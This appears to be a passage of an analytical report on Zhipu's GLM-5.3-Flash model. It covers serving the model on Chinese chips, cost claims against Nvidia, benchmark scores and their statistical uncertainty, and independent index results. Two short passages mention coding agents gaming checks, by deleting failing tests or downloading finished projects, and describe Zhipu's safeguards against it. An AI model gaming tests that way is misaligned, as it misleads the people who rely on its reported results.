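GLM-5.3 improved the system that serves a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, although Zhipu describes this as a feedback loop in which the model improved the system that serves it. Zhipu hasn't published how many kernels the agent wrote or how long the engineers would have needed without it, so the size of the agent's contribution is unknown.

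### The comparison with Nvidia

Zhipu reports that all this work tripled the system's end-to-end performance compared with its first version on the same hardware. A first version on unfamiliar chips can be very slow, so the chips could still be well behind Nvidia's. For example, if the first version ran at 15% of the speed of an Nvidia GPU, the final one would run at 45%.

The bolder claim is that hardware efficiency and cost per token are now "comparable to mainstream NVIDIA GPUs". Zhipu hasn't published the throughput, power use or price behind it, and it doesn't specify which GPU it means. Cost per token is

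*hourly cost of a chip ÷ tokens it processes per hour*

Zhipu's claim could be true even if its chips are only half as fast. A chip that costs $2 an hour and processes 20 million tokens in that hour works out to 10 cents per million tokens, as does one that costs $1 an hour and processes 10 million. "Hardware efficiency" is just as ambiguous, since it may mean the share of its own peak speed that a chip reaches.

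Larger batches make tokens cheaper but slow down every user's answer, so a fair cost comparison holds the speed per user constant. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B* does this, by default at 125 tokens a second. In SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*, Nvidia's chips were up to five times as cost-efficient as AMD's on the larger GLM-5.3, at 150 tokens a second per user. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to the current state of AMD's software and argues that even free AMD chips wouldn't have closed it. AMD trails despite having spent years on its software, so Zhipu's claim to have caught up on less familiar chips needs numbers to support it.

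Alderson doubts it. The specifications alone suggest that the 910C does a third to a half as much work per watt as Rubin. After allowing for smaller batches, less mature software and the overhead of connecting more chips, Alderson guesses that it produces roughly a fifth as many tokens per watt. Electricity usually makes up 10–20% of the cost of running a cluster.

If electricity makes up 15% of an Nvidia operator's costs, the operator spends $15 of every $100 on power and $85 on everything else. To match that operator's cost per token while using five times the electricity at the same rates, Zhipu would spend $75 on power and have only $25 for everything else. If its electricity were half the price, it would have about $62. That might be feasible with cheap chips, but managing on $25 looks very hard.

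The claim is much easier to believe if the comparison is with an older GPU. Alderson puts the 910C at around 60% of the speed of Nvidia's four-year-old H100, so it could match the H100 on cost per token if it were about 40% cheaper to run. "Mainstream" could well mean the H100 or a similar GPU, in which case the claim may hold for the GPUs many companies still use but not for the ones Nvidia now sells.

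Zhipu's accounts provide some indirect evidence. The company told investors that its cost per token had fallen by about 80% since the start of the year. *智谱业绩会：相较收入增速，收入构成，下一代基座模型已在推进* (李, 2026) linked this to the deployment of Chinese chips on the scale of 100,000. The gross margin on Zhipu's paid access rose from −0.4% to 24.6%, so it now sells tokens for more than they cost to serve. But the accounts end on 30 June, almost two months before GLM-5.3-Flash, and cover all of Zhipu's hardware. A higher share of cached input would also lower the average cost per token on any chip.

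Users can at least measure speed. Alderson found Zhipu's own service noticeably slower than Western providers running the same weights. Slower memory could explain the difference, but so could heavy traffic.

### What the trial traffic implies per chip

The trial allows a rough estimate of the load on each chip. LatePost's total of 50 trillion tokens in five days, spread over 100,000 chips, gives

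*50 trillion ÷ (5 × 86,400 seconds) ÷ 100,000 ≈ 1,160 tokens per second per chip*

Most of this was input that the engine had probably already cached. If the traffic had 79 input tokens for every output token, as in Artificial Analysis's tests, and 95% of the input came from the cache, each chip processed about 57 new input tokens and generated about 14 output tokens a second.

At 36 billion operations per token, that comes to around 2.6 trillion operations a second, or less than 0.2% of the 910C's peak. Without caching, it would still be only 2.6%. Attention and image encoding would add to this, and peak-hour traffic was above the average, but the chips still seem to have used very little of their computing capacity.

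Zhipu may have used many of the chips for its paying customers at the same time, or kept them in reserve for the 100 trillion tokens a day that OpenCode had advertised. Ox Alpha may also have run on far fewer than 100,000 chips. The traffic isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct, because a fraction of the cluster could have handled it.

The estimate above can't show how efficient the chips are either, because it averages over nights and quiet hours. SemiAnalysis measured 52,305 tokens per second per chip for Nvidia's GB300 on the larger GLM-5.3, about 45 times the estimate, but it loads the chips as heavily as the chosen speed per user allows. Some of the gap could therefore come from periods of low demand rather than slower chips.

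Some early commentators mistook capacity for use. According to 龙, in *智谱新模型“牛来”跑在10万国产卡上，SemiAnalaysis评价“英伟达护城河再受考验*, SemiAnalysis wrote that 100 trillion free tokens a day were running on Chinese chips. That figure was the advertised limit, about ten times the actual traffic.

### Training hardware

Zhipu hasn't disclosed which chips it used to train GLM-5.3-Flash.

Since GLM-5, the press has often confused training a model on Chinese chips with running it on them. A Machine Herald headline called GLM-5 the first frontier model trained entirely on Chinese hardware, and the website Intelligibberish said it was trained on 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips. Neither claim seems to come from Zhipu. Digital Applied noted that the company had confirmed only that GLM-5 could run on Ascend and other Chinese chips. The chip work that Old Zhang's AI Learning describes from the technical report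 is also about running the model. Intelligibberish also gives the number of active parameters as 44 billion instead of 40 billion, which makes its account less credible.

Zhipu's silence is some evidence that it did not train its flagship entirely on Ascend chips. In January it announced that it had trained GLM-Image, a much smaller image generator, entirely on those chips. If it had done the same with its flagship a month later, it would have had good reason to announce that too.

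The amount of arithmetic isn't the obstacle. Training GLM-5.3-Flash took roughly 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If a 910C peaks at 0.8 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second and reaches 30% of that in practice, 10,000 of them would take about 15 days to do that many.

Training is harder to run than inference. During training, all the chips work on the same model and have to exchange results at every step, so a single faulty chip can stop the whole run, and a subtle error in a kernel can spoil weeks of work. During inference, a failed server interrupts a few hundred users, and the engine sends their requests elsewhere, so it makes sense for a company to move inference to new chips first.

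Zhipu may still depend on foreign chips for training. New US limits on renting advanced chips abroad may delay GLM-5.5, and these limits would hardly matter if Zhipu could train the model on Chinese chips.

### China's dependence on Nvidia

SemiAnalysis saw the launch, which came a day after OpenAI announced its own inference chip, Jalapeño, as another test of Nvidia's "CUDA moat", the advantage Nvidia has because so much AI software is written for its platform. Zhipu's engine is an example of how a company can get around CUDA. Someone still has to write kernels for each new chip and each new kind of layer, but that work costs less if an agent can do much of it. SemiAnalysis repeated Zhipu's cost claim without testing it.

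The brokers in CFi.CN's market note called the cluster a substantive breakthrough for China's self-reliance and expected it to bring more orders for Chinese chips. Tian Feng, the former SenseTime research head, argued that Chinese developers can now improve the model and the hardware together. All About Industries wrote that one might conclude from the launch that the US sanctions had failed.

That conclusion goes too far. The controls have made Chinese companies use slower chips with less memory, and much of Zhipu's engineering compensates for that. The controls have also given these companies a strong reason to do this engineering, which may permanently reduce Nvidia's sales in China.

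Alderson is impressed by the cluster but thinks inference is the easy part, since AMD, Google and Amazon also have competitive inference chips. Alderson thinks manufacturing is holding China back. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints finer circuits than older methods, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. Without them, Chinese factories can't get far below the "7-nanometre" generation. Alderson doesn't expect China to produce chips in volume with its own EUV machines before 2030 and thinks the gap with Western chips will probably widen until then.

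China can partly compensate by building more chips. Alderson estimates that about ten of the Huawei chips are needed to match one Rubin. China has the power stations and engineers for this, but it also needs enough high-bandwidth memory, which the export controls also restrict. Alderson suspects that Huawei uses two kinds of memory in the 950 series because it can't get enough of the faster one.

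Larger models will be harder to serve on Chinese-made chips. Zhipu designed GLM-5.3-Flash for cheap inference, with few active parameters and a small cache, so it is about as easy to serve on these chips as a model of its ability can be. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, and just holding them at 8 bits would take 32 chips with 96 gigabytes each, compared with 11 chips with 288 gigabytes each. Chips also spend more time exchanging results when more of them share a model. Serving GLM-5.5 on Chinese chips at a competitive price and speed would be much stronger evidence that Zhipu can do without Nvidia for inference.

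## Zhipu's own coding and agent tests

Zhipu's main evidence that GLM-5.3-Flash performs well is a set of six coding and agent benchmarks. In its documentation, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, Zhipu concludes that the model beats GLM-5.2 on all six and is "approaching" Claude Opus 4.8 overall. The first three columns below come from Eden AI's copy of Zhipu's results. The last comes from the GLM-5.3 model card, the page that accompanies that model's files.

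| Benchmark | GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3 | 81.0 | 85.0 | 88.2 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 63.4 | 46.2 | 58.0 | 66.9 |
| AutomationBench v1.0.6 | 48.8 | 26.2 | 41.0 | 48.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 26.3 | 20.4 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 55.3 | 54.7 | 57.9 | 62.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating) | 1773 | 1504 | 1582 | 1769 |

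"Approaching" is an odd word for these results, because GLM-5.3-Flash scores well above Opus 4.8 on three of the tests and slightly below it on the other three.

### What the six benchmarks measure

- **Terminal-Bench 2.1** gives an agent a computer's command line and a job, such as getting a broken program to compile. Automatic tests then check the result. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, and 2.1 is a revision of it.
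- **DeepSWE v1.1** asks an agent to make changes to real open-source software. It has 113 tasks, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed.
- **AutomationBench v1.0.6** tests automation that takes several steps. A task of this kind might be to find an unpaid invoice, write to the customer and update the accounts. Zhipu reports the score as a percentage but doesn't give the number of tasks.
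- **Agents' Last Exam** sets long jobs in an isolated environment, and the benchmark's own evaluation programs score the results. The command-line version has 105 tasks.
- **Humanity's Last Exam** has 2,500 hard academic questions with short answers. "With tools" means that the model can do things like search the web or run a calculation. Zhipu had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judge the answers.
- **GDPval-AA v2** asks for finished work from many occupations, such as a report or a spreadsheet. It builds on OpenAI's GDPval, whose public set has 220 tasks. Artificial Analysis compares the models' results in pairs and turns the wins and losses into a rating, as in chess.

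On the usual chess scale, a lead of *d* rating points means that the stronger side should win a share of

*1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

of the comparisons. GLM-5.3-Flash leads Opus 4.8 by 191 points, so it should win about 75% of them. This is also the one result of the six that Zhipu didn't produce itself.

### DeepSWE and the role of chance

Many older programming tests use bugs whose fixes are already public, so a model may have seen the fixes during training. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmark results, DeepSWE avoids this because the company Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch for 91 active projects and never submitted the solutions to those projects. The agent also works without internet access. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the tasks cover the programming languages TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust.

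A hand-written program that the agent never sees checks what the finished software does. If the task is to make a download tool retry after a failure, for example, the program could start a server that fails twice and then works, and check whether the file arrives. The name and location of the agent's new function wouldn't affect the result.

With only 113 tasks, luck still plays a large part. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical error from the choice of tasks, is

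*√(p(1 − p)/n)*

For GLM-5.3-Flash this gives a standard error of √(0.634 × 0.366/113), or about 4.5 points. Opus 4.8 has a similar error, and the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points, which is larger than the 5.4-point gap between the two models. The 17.2-point lead over GLM-5.2 is more than two and a half times the error, so it is very unlikely to be luck.

The same formula explains the high scores from the Ox Alpha trial. On ten tasks, the standard error is about 15 points, so a score above 80% was consistent with the 63.4% that Zhipu later reported for the full set.

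This calculation treats the 113 tasks as a sample of all the programming tasks someone might have. For comparing the models on these tasks alone, the only remaining uncertainty is the variation between runs, which is smaller. Verdent, which makes a coding agent, cites the public DeepSWE leaderboard, where GLM-5.3 scores 69% with a margin of 3 points and GLM-5.2 scores 44% with a margin of 2. If Zhipu's averages are about as steady, GLM-5.3-Flash probably does beat Opus 4.8 on these tasks, though it may not in another company's code.

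Comparing the models task by task would help, because only tasks that one model solves and the other fails show a difference between them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* provides task-level results for 68 test subjects, so outsiders can compare any two models in the collection this way.

The leaderboard is also a check on Zhipu's testing. Zhipu reported 66.9 for GLM-5.3, about two points lower than the leaderboard, and 46.2 for GLM-5.2, about two points higher. These differences don't suggest that Zhipu inflates its new models' scores.

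### How the agent software changes a score

The agent software runs the model's commands, passes back the results and selects what to cut when the conversation gets too long. Suppose a test run prints 5,000 lines and the error message is in the last one. If the software passes on only the first 500 lines, the model doesn't receive the error message, but the same model might fix the bug at once if it received the last 500.

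GLM-5.2's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 varied with the agent used. SemiAnalysis lists 81.0 with an agent called Terminus-2 and 82.7 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Zhipu tested GLM-5.3-Flash in Claude Code but compared it with the 81.0 that GLM-5.2 scored in Terminus-2, which gives a lead of 3.3 points. The lead over GLM-5.2's Claude Code score is 1.6 points, or between one and two of the benchmark's 89 tasks. About half of the apparent improvement therefore comes from the agent software.

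DeepSWE doesn't have this problem. Zhipu ran it with mini-swe-agent, a simple agent that works with any model. Harbor, a platform that distributes benchmarks, notes that all the leaderboard scores come from the same agent. DeepSWE's test software can also run Claude Code, OpenCode and others, so a company could test the model in the agent its programmers use, which may give a rather different score.

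### Reasoning effort

Another setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts. GLM-5.3 has three levels: low, high and max. Zhipu recommends max for GLM-5.3-Flash, and users can't turn its reasoning off.

Effort settings can change a score by more than the gap between models. LLM Reference records a DeepSWE test that Anthropic published on 24 July, the day it released Claude Opus 5. One model's score rose from 57.7 at low effort to 68.8 at maximum effort. That 11.1-point difference is about twice GLM-5.3-Flash's lead over Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark. The lead therefore means little unless Opus also ran at a high setting, and Zhipu's note on DeepSWE doesn't give the setting for Opus.

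Higher effort also costs more, because users pay for the reasoning as output. A customer who runs the model at low effort to save money shouldn't expect the scores in Zhipu's table.

### The footnotes

Qubrid AI's *GLM-5.3-Flash Benchmarks* (2026) summarizes the notes on the model card. They are more detailed than the launch announcement:

| Benchmark | Agent software or evaluator | Limits |
|---|---|---|
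| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Claude Code 2.1.207 | 6 hours per task; 65,536 output tokens |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | mini-swe-agent | 6 hours per task; 400,000 tokens of context |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.6 Luna as judge | 163,840 output tokens; 300,000 tokens of context |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Run by Artificial Analysis | Set by Artificial Analysis |

For AutomationBench, the notes give only the version, which fixes how the benchmark handled empty values. Qubrid AI warns against comparing scores from different versions. For Agents' Last Exam, the GLM-5.3 card describes tests in Claude Code at max effort, usually with four hours per task and sometimes up to eight. Zhipu probably tested GLM-5.3-Flash similarly.

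The time limits are generous. Eden AI gives the model's speed as about 50 tokens a second, so it could write roughly a million tokens in six hours. Slow output doesn't lower a model's score under such a limit, but a programmer waiting for an answer would notice the delay.

The DeepSWE and Humanity's Last Exam tests used at most a few hundred thousand tokens of the model's million-token window, so they don't establish how accurate it is on very long texts.

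The notes mostly describe how Zhipu ran its own models and don't give the source of the rivals' scores. Opus 4.8 has the same scores for Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE, AutomationBench and Humanity's Last Exam in the GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash launch tables, so Zhipu evidently reused the earlier numbers. SemiAnalysis writes that Zhipu itself ran the comparisons in the GLM-5.3 table, but at least some of the other companies' scores may still come from their own publications.

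Agents' Last Exam is the exception. Opus 4.8's score rose from 25.7 in the old table to 27.0 in the new one, and GLM-5.2's fell from 23.8 to 20.4, although neither model had changed. Zhipu may have repeated the tests or used a different version of the benchmark. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 26.3, which is 0.7 points below Opus 4.8's new score but 0.6 above its old one. It leads GLM-5.2 by 5.9 points using the new score and by 2.5 using the old one.

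### Z.ai Code Bench

Zhipu wrote Z.ai Code Bench and introduced it with GLM-5.3. According to the GLM-5.3 documentation, the benchmark tests agents in complex development environments on various kinds of tasks meant to resemble what users ask for. It measures the share of tasks that the agent completes and its accuracy on a detailed checklist.

For example, a task might be to add a password reset to a website. The checklist could require that the link expires after an hour, that it works only once and that the old password stops working. An agent that forgets the expiry would fail the task but still get two of the three items right. (Zhipu hasn't published any of the real tasks, so this one is invented.)

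Zhipu ran version 1.0 in Claude Code 2.1.207. The choice of agent is unlikely to put Opus 4.8 at a disadvantage, since Anthropic makes both. The scores in Zhipu's two launch texts are:

| Model | Effort | Score | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | max | 39.5 | — |
| GLM-5.3 | max | 34.5 | about 75,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | high | 31.4 | about 50,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | max | 29.5 | about 120,000 |
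| GLM-5.3-Flash | max | 29.0 | — |
| GLM-5.2 | max | 23.4 | about 96,000 |

Zhipu says only that GLM-5.3-Flash at the lower settings clearly beats GLM-5.2 at every effort level. The larger GLM-5.3 scores higher at high effort than GLM-5.3-Flash does at max, so more reasoning doesn't make up for the difference between them. GLM-5.3 gains another 3.1 points when it goes from high to max, but produces about 50% more output.

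The Chinese announcement, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, presents the benchmark as a test of how the model feels to use and calls the model's coding comparable to that of Opus 4.8. This is Zhipu's most direct claim of parity in coding, and it is based on scores that differ by 0.5 points.

Zhipu hasn't published the number of tasks, so nobody outside the company can calculate the standard error. But it is possible to work out how many tasks would be needed. If the score is the share of completed tasks, a gap of 0.5 points equals two standard errors only when the benchmark has

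*(0.290 × 0.710 + 0.295 × 0.705) / 0.0025² ≈ 66,000*

tasks. A benchmark of long coding tasks with checklists almost certainly has far fewer. With 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.6 points. The true gap could then plausibly lie anywhere between Opus 4.8 leading by 9 points and GLM-5.3-Flash leading by 8. Using the same tasks for both models narrows this range somewhat, as would scoring by checklist, but not enough to make half a point meaningful.

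The result is decent evidence that GLM-5.3-Flash isn't far behind Opus 4.8 on the kind of work Zhipu chose, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is better or that the two are equal.

Keeping the tasks private stops them from leaking into other companies' training data. The benchmark could still favor Zhipu's models, because Zhipu decides what realistic programming work looks like both when it writes the benchmark and when it trains its models.

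For GLM-5.3, Zhipu had agents collect patterns from real work and turn them into training tasks. Another agent tried each task to check that it could be solved. The programs that scored the attempts had to accept a correct solution and reject both an attempt that did nothing and the unsolved starting state. Zhipu also looked through attempts for shortcuts. If a model could pass by deleting a failing test, for instance, the scoring program needed fixing.

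This is a sensible way to train a coding model. But if Zhipu used something similar for GLM-5.3-Flash, the model was trained on tasks that reflect Zhipu's idea of good work, as the benchmark does, while Opus 4.8 was not. That could give Zhipu's model a few extra points even if no benchmark task appeared in its training data.

### What "approaching Opus 4.8" amounts to

Zhipu's full launch table contains two agent and coding tests besides the six. In NL2Repo, an agent must build a whole software project from a written description. Toolathlon Verified tests the use of software tools. With these and Code Bench, there are nine results to compare. A minus sign means GLM-5.3-Flash is behind.

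| Test | Against Opus 4.8 | Against GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | −0.7 | −3.9 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | +5.4 | −3.5 |
| NL2Repo | −13.4 | −1.7 |
| Z.ai Code Bench v1.0 | −0.5 | −5.5 |
| Toolathlon Verified | +2.2 | +5.4 |
| AutomationBench v1.0.6 | +7.8 | +0.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam | −0.7 | −2.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | −2.6 | −7.2 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (rating points) | +191 | +4 |

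Three of the five losses to Opus 4.8 are too small to matter. On Terminal-Bench, the 0.7-point gap is less than one task, if version 2.1 still has 89 tasks. The gap on Agents' Last Exam is also less than one of its 105 tasks, if each task is scored as either solved or failed. The gap on Humanity's Last Exam is a little under two standard errors, so it is probably real but small.

GLM-5.3-Flash clearly loses on NL2Repo, scoring 56.3 against 69.7. An agent could easily cheat on this test by downloading a finished version of the project it is supposed to write, so Zhipu used fixed rules and a language model to catch such cheating. The rivals' scores might be too high if they came from tests with weaker checks, but there is no evidence of that, and 13 points is a large gap to explain this way.

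Some summaries omit the NL2Repo result. *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3-Flash* (van Weelie, 2026) compares the two models on five other tests, of which GLM-5.3-Flash wins four. NL2Repo isn't among Zhipu's own six tests either.

Eden AI concludes from the full table that Opus 4.8 is better at coding and GLM-5.3-Flash is better at several kinds of agent work. The GDPval-AA and AutomationBench results strongly support the claim about agent work. The claim about coding depends almost entirely on NL2Repo, since the models are level on Terminal-Bench and Code Bench, and GLM-5.3-Flash leads on DeepSWE. A more cautious reading is that Opus 4.8 is better at building a large project from scratch and the two are about equally good at changing existing code.

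Terminal-Bench 2.1 may also be too easy to separate good models. All six models in Zhipu's table score between 81.0 and 87.4. On version 3.0, a different and much harder test, GLM-5.2 scored 4.6 and GLM-5.3 scored 28.3, while on version 2.1 they are only 7.2 points apart. Zhipu published version 3.0 results for GLM-5.3 in mid-August but included only version 2.1 in the GLM-5.3-Flash table. A version 3.0 score would have been a better test of whether the smaller model performs as well as GLM-5.3.

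GLM-5.3-Flash scores below the larger GLM-5.3 on six of the nine tests. The gap on Humanity's Last Exam is the most certain, at about five standard errors. GLM-5.3-Flash barely improves on GLM-5.2 there, and the most likely reason is its size, since a model with fewer parameters can store fewer facts. Its deficit on any one of the four coding tests could be chance, but it trails on all four. The two models score about the same on office work and automation, so these results give customers with that kind of work little reason to pay for the larger one.

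## Independent test results

Zhipu's claim to have caught up with Claude Opus 4.8 depends most on an independent score from Artificial Analysis. *GLM-5.3-Flash Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives the model 57 points on version 4.1.1 of the company's Intelligence Index. Opus 4.8 had the same score, according to 智东西's hands-on test, *GLM-5.3-Flash*. At launch, GLM-5.3-Flash ranked first among the 173 models in its price class, where the median score was 18.

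### How the index combines nine tests

The index is a weighted average. Artificial Analysis (2026) published these weights in June with version 4.1:

| Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce office work such as reports and spreadsheets | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete jobs on a computer's command line | 16% |
| τ³-Banking | Use a bank's software tools to help customers | 14% |
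| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer hard academic questions | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions, or admit that it doesn't know | 12% |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific problems | 8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer advanced science questions | 6% |
| AA-LCR | Reason over long documents | 6% |
| CritPt | Solve research-level physics problems | 6% |

The first three tests make up half of the index and have the model work as an agent. AA-Omniscience contributes two scores, one for correct answers (8% of the index) and one for not making things up (4%), so a model that gets few answers right can still earn some points by declining to answer the rest.

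GDPval-AA produces a rating instead of a percentage, which Artificial Analysis converts with

*(rating − 500) / 2000*

GLM-5.3-Flash's rating of 1773 becomes 63.7%. At a weight of 20%, that contributes 12.7 of its 57 points.

The scale sets human performance at 1000. Under the Elo formula used in chess, a rating of 1773 means the model should beat the human work in about 99% of comparisons. But the judges are language models, which may give more credit for thoroughness and neat formatting than a paying client would.

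### What the tie with Opus 4.8 hides

Opus 4.8 scored 56 in June. On 6 August, three weeks before the launch of GLM-5.3-Flash, Artificial Analysis updated the banking test and replaced the language models that grade three of the other tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models moved by less than a point, mostly upwards, which would explain why Opus 4.8 now scores 57. Muse Spark 1.2, however, gained 2.7 points. If new graders can move a score that far, a tie at 57 only means that the two models are within a few points of each other.

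Models with equal totals can also have quite different strengths, as two of the index's nine components show. The GDPval-AA ratings are Artificial Analysis's own. The Humanity's Last Exam scores come from Zhipu's table, in which the models could use tools, so they only approximate what the index measured.

| Component | GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1773 | 1582 | GLM-5.3-Flash +1.9 |
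| Humanity's Last Exam | 55.3 | 57.9 | Opus 4.8 +0.3 |

On these two tests together, GLM-5.3-Flash gains 1.6 index points on Opus 4.8. For the totals to be equal, Opus 4.8 must win those points back on the other seven tests, which have a combined weight of 68%. It therefore has to lead them by an average of

*1.6 / 0.68 ≈ 2.4 points*

Both totals are rounded, so the true figure could be from about 1 to 4 points. The office-work lead is also somewhat uncertain, because it would be worth 1.4 points instead of 1.9 if the index still used Opus 4.8's June rating of 1638.

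A company that wants a model to produce reports and spreadsheets could reasonably prefer GLM-5.3-Flash on this evidence. Opus 4.8 is probably a little better on average across the rest of the index, which is mostly code, science, facts and customer service.

### Token use and cost per task

GLM-5.3-Flash wrote about 150 million tokens to complete the index, 2.3 times the median of 64 million for the models Artificial Analysis compared it with. Artificial Analysis still listed the model as proprietary at that point, so it compared it with models at similar prices, some of which don't reason before they answer. Qubrid AI gives a median of 110 million for open-weights models of similar size, and GLM-5.3-Flash wrote 1.4 times that.

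At the list price of $0.50 per million, this output, including the reasoning, cost

*150 million × $0.50 per million = $75*

which is a little over half of the $138 that Artificial Analysis spent on the whole index. Had the model written only 64 million tokens, the bill would have been about $95, or 31% less.

To get the cost per task, Artificial Analysis divides each test's cost *Cᵢ* by its number of tasks *nᵢ*, then averages the results using the index weights *wᵢ*:

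*cost per task = Σ wᵢ · Cᵢ / nᵢ*

For example, an index might give equal weight to two tests, one with 1,000 quiz questions that cost $10 in total and one with 100 agent tasks that cost $30. The formula gives 0.5 × $0.01 + 0.5 × $0.30, or about 16 cents. Dividing $40 by 1,100 tasks would give less than 4 cents, because most of the tasks are cheap quiz questions.

The resulting cost for GLM-5.3-Flash is $0.09. Zhipu halved its prices for a limited time at launch, which lowers the cost to $0.045 if the discount applies to every kind of token. The costs for GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Opus 5 come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site.

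| Model | Index (version 4.1.1) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, launch discount | 57 | $0.045 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, list price | 57 | $0.09 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | $0.44 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | $0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57 | $1.78 (June) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | $2.34 |

GLM-5.3-Flash costs about an eighth as much per task as GLM-5.3 and a twentieth as much as Opus 4.8. According to 智东西, its price per token is a tenth of GLM-5.3's and a fortieth of Opus 4.8's. Its relative cost per task is therefore higher than token prices suggest, and twice as high in the comparison with Opus 4.8.

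The comparison with Opus 4.8 is rough. When Artificial Analysis introduced the metric in June, it described it as the total cost divided by the number of tasks. If it calculated the $1.78 that way, the weighted figure would probably be higher, because the expensive agent tests have large weights. The saving would then be more than 20-fold.

### Votes from users

Arena is a site where people enter a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. *Chinese LLMs Advance on Arena AI Leaderboard with GLM-5.3-Flash* reports that the model entered the coding ranking in the last week of August in seventh place, with a rating of 1535. Claude Fable 5 led the overall ranking that week with 1508. (Ratings from different categories aren't comparable.)

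ApXML's *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists later results, and the model ranks much lower in several of them. The list includes a score from version 5 of the Intelligence Index, so it dates from October or later.

| Leaderboard | Score | Rank on ApXML |
|---|---|---|
| WebDev Arena (web pages) | 1610 | 35 |
| Text Arena (general questions) | 1475 | 40 |
| Agent Arena (agents) | 1046 | 46 |
| LiveBench, average | 72% | 51 |
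| LiveBench, agentic coding | 57% | 22 |

GLM-5.3-Flash ranks fortieth in Text Arena. Its rating is 33 points below Fable 5's August rating, with dozens of models in between. If the scale hasn't shifted since August, people would prefer Fable 5 in only about 55% of comparisons, a difference users would barely notice.

The WebDev result is more disappointing because Zhipu trained the model specifically to build web pages and correct them from screenshots. One possible reason for the result is that correcting a page requires an agent that can open and view it. If voters compare first versions, the model has no chance to make corrections.

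Arena votes and Zhipu's benchmarks measure different qualities. Voters can judge whether an explanation is clear or a page looks good, but they rarely have time to check whether a program handles an unusual input. A model that is good at long, checkable tasks could therefore do well on Zhipu's benchmarks and still get an ordinary Arena rating.

GLM-5.3-Flash ranks even lower on Agent Arena than on general questions, which doesn't fit this explanation. Of the independent results, its Agent Arena score conflicts most clearly with Zhipu's agent results.

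LiveBench uses questions with definite answers and replaces them regularly so that models can't have memorized them. GLM-5.3-Flash ranks 29 places higher in agentic coding than on average. This matches Zhipu's own results, in which the model does best on agentic tasks and is weaker on knowledge.

ApXML's ranks are less reliable than its scores. For example, it ranks the model 118th on the Intelligence Index, using the version 5 score of 28. The site probably compares this with other models' scores from older versions of the index, which gave nearly every model a higher score.

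### Documents and hands-on tests

LlamaIndex, which makes document-processing software, uses ExtractBench to test how well a model extracts structured data from a file. With an invoice, for example, the model has to put the supplier, the date and every amount in the right fields. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 96.30 on short documents and 51.56 on medium-length ones, according to Qubrid AI's article of 1 September.

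The overall score of 80.75 is close to useless for a buyer. If the benchmark has only these two groups, about 65% of the weight must be on short documents:

*0.65 × 96.30 + 0.35 × 51.56 ≈ 80.6*

A law firm with mostly longer contracts would probably get a result nearer 52. Qubrid AI recommends splitting long files before extraction, which is sensible, though a clause on page 30 may depend on a definition on page 2. The low score also casts doubt on how useful the million-token window is for this kind of work. However, the model had to extract all the data in one go, and an agent that could check its own results might do better.

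智东西's journalists tried the model on everyday jobs the night after the launch, using ZCode:

- They photographed half a page of a mock civil service exam, with text missing and notes scribbled all over it. The model noticed the gaps, listed the complete questions and answered all but one correctly.
- It summarized a 58-page master's thesis in five and a half minutes.
- It turned charts of a fictional dessert shop's sales into a slide presentation, with newly drawn charts and business advice.
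- It searched the web and wrote a 36-page guide to job hunting for journalism graduates. 智东西 praised the detail and layout but didn't report checking the facts.
- It wrote a visual theme for another company's coding agent. The theme had problems after installation, and the journalist sent error messages and screenshots until the model had fixed them.

The thesis result is compatible with ExtractBench because an extraction task counts a missing amount as an error, while a summary can leave out a table without anyone noticing.

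These tests support Zhipu's claim that the model is useful for office work as well as coding. But 智东西 ran each task once, chose the tasks itself and gave no other model the same prompts, so the results don't help rank GLM-5.3-Flash against Opus 4.8.

### The harder index of autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis changed its index three times in the two months after the launch, and GLM-5.3-Flash's score fell from 57 to 28 even though the model didn't change. Many of the old tests had become too easy, so Artificial Analysis replaced them with harder ones.

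| Index version | GLM-5.3-Flash | GLM-5.3 | Cost per task, GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 57 | 60 | $0.09 |
| 4.3 | 42 | 44 | $0.25 |
| 5 | 28 | 32 | $0.58 |

Version 4.2 came first, on 4 September. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models had nearly exhausted it, and added two tests:

- **AA-Briefcase** simulates business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files.
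- **GDP.pdf** asks questions about long professional documents. A model gets credit only if its answer meets every criterion.

The update also increased the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%, so training on public tests now raises a model's score less.

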